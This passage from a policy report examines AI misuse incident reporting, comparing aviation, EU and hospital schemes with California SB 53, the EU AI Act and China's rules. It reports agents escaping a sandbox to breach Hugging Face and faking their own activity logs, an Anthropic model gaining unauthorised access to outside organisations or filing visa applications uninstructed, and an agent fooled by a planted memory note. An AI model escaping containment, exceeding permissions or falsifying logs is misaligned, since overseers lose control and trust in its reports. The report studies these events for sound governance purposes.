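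Hersman cites a similar proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for a single federal point for information about AI risks, and the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues also included government sharing of classified intelligence with AI companies among their priorities. As of late 2026, the fusion centre was still only a proposal. It would be a poor source of public knowledge, since everyone who worked there would presumably need a security clearance.

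### People outside the group

Closed groups have advantages. Six companies that deal with each other regularly can notice when one takes information but never contributes any, which eases the free-riding problem in Gordon and colleagues' model. They can also discuss a working jailbreak with much less risk than on a public mailing list. Sharing among six developers is clearly better than no sharing at all.

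Smaller developers benefit less from the arrangement, and it could even leave them worse off. Suppose criminals can choose among ten developers, six of which share warnings. Someone banned by one of the six who picks another developer at random has a five in nine chance of choosing one that has been warned about him. If he knows which companies share, he will go to one of the other four. Misusers already switch models to find weaker safeguards, as the virology platform did. Better defences at the six largest companies may therefore push some misuse towards developers with fewer staff to catch it, and towards downloadable models that nobody monitors.

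Independent researchers find many of the flaws, but they are also mostly outside the sharing arrangement. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that reporting a flaw to one developer does not get the report to others any sooner. The person who found it has to contact each company separately, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one Forum member might also be warning the other five, but would have no way of knowing. Researchers also cannot use the shared material to study which safeguards fail most often, unless a member passes it on as safety research.

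The public may benefit from safer models without hearing about the warnings that improved them. But they also have to decide whether voluntary sharing is enough or the law should require more. They could more easily judge the Forum's case for voluntary channels if the Forum published how many warnings members exchanged each year, how long the warnings took to arrive and how many accounts members banned as a result.

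## Anonymised and legally protected reporting

Threat-intelligence groups collect information from organisations, so an organisation's lawyers can stop it from sharing any. Another approach is to take reports from individuals and promise not to punish them for what they admit, as American aviation has done for 50 years.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, grew out of a near miss and a crash in 1974. In October that year, the crew of an airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), this led the aviation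 regulator to ask NASA for a way to spread such warnings.

### From the pilot to the alert

In a typical report from NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot flying up the Californian coast strayed into controlled airspace near Monterey for about a minute. The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace boundaries, but added that air traffic control had not answered at least four radio calls and that reception on that stretch of coast had been poor for years. An inspector who knew only about the violation could have punished the pilot without learning about the radio problem.

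Anyone can file a report. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent almost half of those received in June 2026, and flight attendants, private pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics sent most of the rest. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. The FAA recognised from the start that people would not trust a system run by their own regulator, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's analysts are mostly pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

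NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens next:

1. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
2. They group reports that describe the same event.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the person who filed the report.
4. NASA removes identifying details and returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as a stamped receipt.
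5. The cleaned record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Because aviation safety analysts group reports before removing names, they can tell when a pilot and a controller have described the same event. The response firm and the insurer in an extortion case can't match their records this way while each hides its clients' names from the other. The drawback of removing names is that nobody can ask the reporter further questions once the strip with their contact details has been returned to them.

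If a report points to a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It sends a bulletin for urgent problems and a notice for lesser ones, and it also discusses some in a monthly call with the FAA and others. NASA can't order anyone to act, but after one notice about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

### What the pilot gets in return

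The FAA makes two promises, set out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). It won't use a report to punish anyone, and it won't ask NASA who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified
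- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

The returned strip is the proof. The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's article, describes a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot did not qualify for the waiver.

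The exception for crimes matters most for AI misuse. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with names attached, and its examples, such as hijackings and bomb threats, include crimes committed by someone other than the reporter. Such reports are a minor part of the aviation scheme, but nearly every report of AI misuse would describe a crime, so a scheme that copied this rule would disclose almost every reporter's name. An AI version would have to protect people who honestly report someone else's crime.

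### What 12,000 reports a month can't measure

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026 and issued 35 alerts. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database.

These numbers don't measure how often something goes wrong. The FAA warns against using the reports to measure trends, because some people have never heard of the system and others don't think their incident was serious enough to report. NASA also doesn't verify the accounts, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders later show.

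Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and passed 100,000 again in 2023. NASA called that rise a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but it means a rise in reports can be a good sign rather than evidence of more safety problems.

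### Europe's duty to report

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) protects people who report safety events and makes some reporting compulsory. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and certain other staff must report significant safety events within 72 hours of learning of them, usually to their employer, which then has up to 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer finds a safety risk when it analyses the event, it must send the authority any preliminary results within 30 days and should normally send the final results within three months. Voluntary channels cover lesser events and people who have no duty to report.

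The regulation distinguishes two levels of de-identification. "Disidentified" information contains no personal data, such as names and addresses. "Anonymised" information also leaves out the organisation's name and anything else that could reveal who was involved. Safety authorities have full access to a central European database, while airlines and manufacturers must request information and generally get only anonymised or combined data about matters outside their own operations.

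The EU adopted this division after de-identification under an earlier directive had left safety authorities without crucial facts about events (European Commission, *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, 2021). Member states had also held data back because they feared others would use it to compare safety records for commercial purposes.

Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Governments must generally not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law takes precedence. Someone who deliberately hides an event they had a duty to report loses the protection. But the regulation leaves injured people free to sue under national law, which is what the haulage company's counsel fears most.

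### Privilege for hospitals

American hospitals have the legal protection for incident reports that data breach lawyers would want. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them for many hospitals. The Act makes those reports and the resulting analysis privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain them. The patient can still get the medical records, just as someone suing over a data breach can still get the server logs. In criminal cases, a judge may order disclosure after reviewing the material privately. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

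In 2017 Florida's highest court ruled that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to produce. By the same logic, an AI developer might not be able to shield a report by sending it to a protected body if another law already required the developer to write it.

If the haulage company had a similar body to report to, its response firm could write down how the man got in, and counsel would have much less reason to forbid it.

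### Whether the schemes improve safety

NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. It can point to changes that drew on the reports, including a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical parts of a flight and the development of equipment that warns of collisions. These changes are good evidence that people use the reports, but weaker evidence of how much safer the reports made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving at the same time.

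The European evidence has a similar weakness. In *Aviation safety* (2021), the European Commission concluded that the regulation had contributed to safer flying, but it was judging its own law. The regulation also took effect across the whole EU at once, in November 2015, so researchers can't compare member states with and without it, as they did for American breach-notification laws.

The best-known figures for hospitals come from a survey that the US health department's inspector general reported in 2019. It found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent harm. These hospitals had chosen to work with one, so they were likely to think well of it. The case for all three schemes therefore depends mostly on examples of individual hazards that were fixed after people reported them. These examples are enough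 to justify a cheap voluntary system, but a government can't use them to estimate how many AI attacks such a system would prevent.

### MITRE's scheme and the proposed federal hub

AI already has one such scheme. In October 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, launched an AI incident-sharing initiative with more than 15 companies. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing it to trusted members. It is unclear how much companies use the scheme. MITRE also can't offer an equivalent of the FAA's waiver, because it can't promise that regulators or courts won't act against those who report. MITRE designed the scheme for AI systems in general, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* argues that agents need a different kind of report, which traces a long chain of actions.

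The proposed federal hub would be larger. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, asks Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. The hub would probably sit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but doesn't punish companies. Robusto proposed much the same hub in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the two documents aren't independent support for the idea.

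Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report to the hub, and could choose to reveal their names only to its staff. The reporting form would have few required fields and many optional ones. It would record whether someone had misused the system on purpose, to help separate misuse from actions the system took without instruction. Companies that let other contributors see a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. Croxton and colleagues put the hub's cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

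The hub would be less separate from regulators than NASA is. Croxton and colleagues would let its staff pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, adding that "steps should be taken to minimize retribution" against companies that report voluntarily. A cautious lawyer would want those steps written into the statute. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also favour reporting of harmful AI events, and expect existing regulators to deal with the risks it uncovers. Involving regulators might get problems fixed sooner, but the FAA had NASA collect aviation reports in order to keep reporting separate from punishment.

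Two bills in the 2023–24 US Congress came close to proposing this kind of reporting. The Secure AI Act would have set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have required only a study of such a database, passed a House committee in September 2024. Neither became law.

### Six developers are too few to hide among

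Suppose the six developers in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement also send reports to a neutral body, which removes the names and circulates the rest. One developer reports the haulage case, and the circulated version mentions that the man reached the agent through a cloud reseller. If only three of the six sell through resellers, readers can tell that the report came from one of those three.

The report then explains that the cover story worked all weekend because of the agent's long-term memory. On Saturday morning the agent saved a note there that the user was an authorised tester, and it treated the note as fact in every later session. If only one of the three remaining developers offers an agent with that kind of memory, anyone who knows the market can identify the company from this detail.

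The same thing can happen with almost any details. Suppose each detail fits the developer that reported, and has a 50% chance of fitting each of the other five. The chance that only the right developer fits everything in the report is then:

| Details published | Chance that they identify the developer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 72% |

Anonymous reporting hides pilots much better than AI developers because there are far more pilots. If each detail ruled out half of the remaining candidates, it would take about 17 details to single out one pilot among 100,000, but no more than three to single out one developer among six. Until 1995 the aviation database left out even the make and model of the aircraft, according to the FAA. Including them makes it possible to spot a fault in one type of aircraft, and the pilot is still hard to identify because thousands may fly that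 type. Naming the AI model in a misuse report would be just as useful, but it would immediately identify the developer.

The neutral body could protect the developer by deleting the detail about memory. The other five developers would then read only that an agent had believed a false claim of permission, which they already know can happen. They would not learn to check what their own agents remember, and that was the reason to circulate the report.

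*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which drew on 23 experts and appeared in September 2026, explains why this conflict is worse for agents than for simpler AI systems. It concerns attackers who take over someone else's agent. The man in the haulage case gave orders to his own agent, but an investigator would need much the same records either way. These include everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the tools it used, its written reasoning, and how far it acted without a person's approval. Each may reveal a trade secret or how one company's product works.

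The paper recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. This would work with a large pool of reports, but if six developers filed 60 reports a year on a form with five questions and four possible answers to each, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and most reports would probably have a unique one. Broader categories would make the developer harder to identify, but would also give less information about the incident. Dropping free text would also remove the part of aviation reports that the FAA considers a rich source of information about hazards. The Monterey pilot's remark about radio reception, for example, might not have fitted any category.

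Publishing only totals is not entirely safe either. The paper warns that a competitor could file reports designed to expose someone else's. For example, if the neutral body publishes a category once it holds five reports, a rival could file four false ones. If the category then appeared, the rival would know that at least one other company had suffered that kind of incident. Checking who files would make this harder, but the neutral body would then have to know who its reporters are.

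A better compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail, as the paper suggests and European aviation already does. The neutral body's analysts could see the full haulage report and privately ask all six developers whether their agents treat remembered claims as verified. Each developer would learn what to check without hearing whose agent had failed. The analysts would need to understand the systems well enough to find the cause themselves, and the developer involved would have to trust them with records it would never show a rival.

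### Who could file, and what would stop them

The haulage case has at least four possible reporters, and each has agreed to different confidentiality terms. The table lists typical restrictions, but individual contracts vary.

| Possible reporter | What they could add | What stands in the way | Who could give permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | The prompts, and why the filter missed them | Confidentiality terms in the employment contract, promises to customers about their data | The developer |
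| Response firm's investigator | How the man moved through the company's network | The three-way contract with counsel, and the NDA | The victim, through counsel |
| Victim | The damage, the ransom, the weak password | Settlement terms, conditions in the insurance policy, counsel's advice | The victim, sometimes with the insurer's or the other side's consent |
| Insurer | How many similar claims it has paid, and their cost | Its duty of confidence to the policyholder | The policyholder |

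The FAA's waiver would do little for most of these people. Pilots who file a report have usually made a mistake and want to keep their licences. The investigator in the haulage case has done nothing wrong and has no licence at stake, but could lose the next job from that law firm. The investigator needs permission to speak, and a regulator's promise can't override a contract with a private company unless a law allows it.

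Developers' staff may also have signed agreements not to criticise their employer. Croxton and colleagues cite 2024 reports that OpenAI used such agreements to stop employees from disclosing safety concerns. They suggest copying the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have barred employers from preventing or punishing disclosures to the government. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

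Removing the employee's name would not replace legal protection against retaliation. Perhaps five people at the developer worked on the man's account, so a manager who read a detailed report about it could probably guess who had filed it, even if the reporting body never leaked a name.

Victims are free to report more than they may think, since the weak password and the ransom are facts about their own business. But a detailed account by their investigators carries the same legal risks as any other written report. Hospitals can send such an account to an outside body because Congress made it privileged by law, but no federal law gives the haulage company the same protection for a voluntary report to MITRE.

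## AI incident-reporting rules and whether they cover misuse

AI incident-reporting rules put the duty to report on the developer, who has the prompts, whereas breach-notification laws put it on the victim, who often can't tell that an AI agent took part. If one of these rules had covered the haulage case, the developer that banned the man on the Tuesday would also have had to report the incident.

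According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California passed SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice |
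| New York RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
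| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" linked to the system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | The market surveillance authority where it happened |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI, Article 14 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Illegal content, or a user engaged in illegal activity | None stated | The competent authorities |

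The New York and Illinois dates come from Fischer and Presta, and the Article 73 deadlines from *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act matters least for misuse. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the article applies to high-risk systems. That legal category mostly covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a general coding agent would usually fall outside it. The European Commission planned to apply the article from August 2026, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

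### Testing California's definition against misuse

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the Act, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
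- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that New York and Illinois define the term as California does, so a type of misuse that falls outside California's definition should fall outside theirs too.

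The robbery of the haulage company clearly doesn't count as theft of weights, because the man used a stolen key to a running service and never accessed the weights. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights themselves would come closer, but the developer would not have to report the theft to California under this heading until somebody was hurt.

The phrase "loss of control" also fits misuse badly, because the misuser still controls the agent. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so if an extortionist's agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, the developer could still argue that the agent had done what its user wanted.

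The definition of catastrophic risk mentions crime and sets two tests. First, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Second, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the last case, its conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

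Extortion is on that list, but the ransoms fall far short of $1 billion. The criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 sometimes demanded more than $500,000. At $500,000 each, 2,000 victims would have had to pay in full to reach that total, and the Act would have to treat all 2,000 cases as one incident. Ransoms are only part of the damage, so an attack through widely used software might reach $1 billion, but the haulage company case never would.

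The supervision requirement is odder. A criminal who approves each step of an attack arguably supervises the agent, which would take the attack outside the definition however much it cost. If the criminal left the agent to run unattended, the attack might fall within the definition. The Act doesn't settle whether a criminal's supervision is "meaningful", but a court could decide that it isn't, since people who write about human oversight of AI usually mean someone who would stop it from doing harm.

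Espionage raises the same problem. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in the Chinese campaign it reported in 2025, so the dispute would be over whether the work humans did amounted to supervision. The loss is also hard to value. The Act counts intangible property, which could include trade secrets, but a company still has its files after a spy copies them. A fall in its share price doesn't count, because the Act excludes lost equity value. Surveillance of the kind Anthropic found in Mali usually wouldn't qualify, regardless of supervision or loss, because monitoring phones through a state's own system need not involve a cyberattack or any of the listed crimes.

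The legislature included theft by false pretence, so a fully automated scam could qualify in principle. But the reported losses from all the AI-related complaints that the FBI's complaint centre received in 2025 totalled $893 million, which would have been too small to qualify even if one gang had been behind them all.

The reporting rules fit biological misuse better. The provision on weapons help doesn't mention supervision, so it clearly covers a person who uses a model to make a pathogen. But it applies only after mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the request about making chikungunya spread more easily, which Anthropic's filter blocked, would not be reportable under it.

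The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. The man in the haulage case did deceive the developer by claiming to be a security tester, but the Act covers only deception by the model. If he had told the agent to disguise its commands from the developer's monitoring, and it had obeyed, the developer would have had to decide whether robbing one haulier showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It would probably have decided that it didn't.

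Lowering the $1 billion threshold would only partly help. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In a misuse case, the developer mostly sees what the user attempted, while the victim knows how much money was lost. Even if the Act covered losses above $100,000, the developer in the haulage company case might not know that anyone had paid.

### Who sees a report in California

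SB 53 requires developers' incident reports to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The emergency office Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where members of the public can also file reports confidentially, so the haulage company could try to report the case itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

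The Act exempts developers' reports from California's public-records law. The office or the state attorney general may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's security and national security. Victims and rival developers are not among the permitted recipients, so even if a report described exactly how someone deceived an agent with a cover story, the developers best placed to use that information would have no right to see it.

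From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

Confidentiality makes developers more likely to report. Under SB 53, developers with revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. In Laube and Böhme's model, a company that expected disclosure to cost it $9 million would report only if it thought it had at least a 90% chance of being caught. If confidential filing cut that cost to $100,000, a 9% chance would be enough. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to inspect a developer's logs, so the actual chance of being caught may be low.

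The state might find out from an employee. The Act bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain staff from going to the attorney general or a federal authority. It protects only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This provision would not protect an employee who thought the developer should have warned the haulage company, though California's general whistleblower law might.

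### The EU's looser wording and China's broad duty

The EU's definition is more open to misuse. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
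- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition has no billion-dollar threshold and doesn't depend on who was supervising the agent. Because it includes the word "indirectly", it should still cover a theft when a criminal chose to use the system to steal.

It is unclear which misuse incidents count as "serious" under the AI Act. A $300,000 demand is serious for a haulier with 400 employees, but the Act doesn't say whether to measure harm against the victim's size. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this. Espionage against a government ministry might not disrupt anything irreversibly, so a developer would have to consider whether stolen personal data amounts to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A dating scam that took small sums from thousands of people might count as serious only if their losses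 were added together.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more guidance. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise a first report within two days if their model's involvement led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks, making it the clearest commitment in any of the Western rules to report something like the 2025 extortion campaign, but the code is voluntary. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding either.

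The Commission has also tried to reassure lawyers. Its reporting template for general-purpose models states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Breach counsel would want more protection than this, because a report that admits nothing may still contain facts that help someone who sues. American hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations, by contrast, are privileged.

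China's rule covers misuse most clearly. Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services requires a provider that finds a user doing something illegal to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records, and report to the authorities. It sets no minimum level of harm, so a Chinese developer that caught the man would have had to report him. The developer would also have had to preserve the evidence, which none of the American state laws requires for a case of this size. But such a broad reporting duty is more dangerous when the authority that receives the reports also punishes criticism of the government. Chinese law makes some political speech illegal, so the rule can oblige a company to report a dissident.

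*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also lists criminal misuse among the most pressing AI risks.

### How officials judged the Hugging Face breach

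The first big test of these laws came when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to, so it was not a case of misuse. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a California Assembly committee on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more hesitant conclusion in July. Nobody had died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category was left. They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet.

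California's AI law excludes a test only if it was designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably didn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly and gives it as another reason the escape fell outside the law, saying it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

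On August 26, after the hearing, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes it more likely that the models deceived their developer, but it doesn't answer the question about catastrophic risk. The emergency office has still defended the law's limited scope. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has separately announced an investigation into the hack.

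In Europe, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), describes the step as a set of information requests. The office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Besides the Hugging Face breach, it asked about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

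Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's reporting rules cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a reportable incident because it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure or serious property damage.

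A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office still knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The European requests are a better sign than the Californian decision that reporting rules can cover misuse. The AI Office did not have to prove that the Act required a report before it could ask for more information. Bot Mutiny quotes the office's political chief, Henna Virkkunen, saying that the requests also covered "monitoring how models are used". A developer that must explain how it monitors use may have to reveal how it finds misuse. But the office can only ask about incidents it has heard of, so it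 has no reason to ask about a private case like the haulage company's.

### Federal measures in autumn 2026

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when their agents break out, according to Fischer and Presta. In the autumn of 2026, the White House tried to get such reports without a law. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which commits them to several layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

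Hoefer writes that after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications without instruction, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). However, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. A developer that ignored the demand would risk angering the administration, which is a real threat to a company that wants government contracts, but developers wouldn't know which incidents they must disclose or how soon.

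The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published a much more precise document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, including preserving evidence, contacting affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the isolated environments where developers test models.

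The guidance centres on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The man in the haulage case told his agent to break in, so his attack is excluded whether he counts as the operator or an adversary. For the same reason, a footnote excludes cases in which an agent follows commands an attacker has hidden in a web page.

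This distinction makes sense for engineers, because fixing an agent that disobeys is a different job from stopping an attacker who uses one. It works less well for victims, who may not know which kind of incident they are dealing with. Hugging Face couldn't tell for five days whether a person had sent the agent that broke into its systems. The guidance asks developers to set up a channel where affected outsiders can report control incidents, and the haulage company's investigator could reasonably use one without knowing whether a person was behind the incident. But if the developer then found a human attacker, the guidance has no instructions for what to do next.

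Another footnote contrasts control incidents with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, using an existing federal definition. That definition includes any violation of law or of "acceptable use policies", so read literally, it covers every account that a developer bans for hacking. But it doesn't require private developers to report anything.

Victims can report misuse to the federal government through the voluntary CISA form that Mascellino describes, but only if they recognise that AI was involved. Developers might eventually use a system being designed by Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders. Stan reports that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Because a jailbreak usually involves someone trying to make a model misbehave, this system is the most likely federal channel for misuse reports. It is much less clear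 whether it would cover a fraud in which every request looked harmless. The task force's 120 days run until mid-February 2027.

NIST may provide the third. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for a workshop in May 2026, describes plans for separate recommendations on responding to AI misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. The agency's report on the workshop, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November, covers harm from misuse but lists the sharing of incident information as future work. For now, developers have detailed federal advice on agents that break into a company on their own, but very little on customers who instruct agents to do so.

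### The dispute over narrow thresholds

The emergency office told Mission Local that the legislature never meant SB 53 to cover all of AI companies' security incidents. A narrower scope makes some sense, because reporting the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analysed would have meant about 16 reports a week from one developer, many of them about amateurs who harmed nobody. A small office could easily miss a serious one among them. Narrow rules also limit how much customer information companies must give the state, as the Chinese rule illustrates.

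But volume alone isn't a strong objection. NASA's aviation analysts receive about 12,000 reports a month, so 832 would be roughly two days' work for them. California could also ask for brief reports of minor cases and longer ones of serious cases. Arnold and Llerena find it strange that the state sets such a high bar for a report that contains so little. They also argue that if a law covers only mass casualties or enormous losses, officials will mostly receive reports of events they already know about. A cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage would be in the news long before the 15-day deadline.

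Their best argument is that a developer may need to do the kind of investigation a report ought to prompt before it knows whether it has to report. It must work out whether a model deceived it and whether the episode shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that looks less closely will find fewer incidents it has to report.

Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than those that don't. By October, the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed incidents. The questions were reasonable, but other developers will have noticed that they went to companies that had disclosed incidents, which may discourage them from disclosing their own.

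Some of the people behind SB 53 now want it to do more. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told KQED in July that the law was strong but unfinished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, the broader bill the governor vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. The governor's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The Act schedules a yearly review, starting by January 1, 2027, of the definitions that determine which models and developers it applies to, but the review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident.

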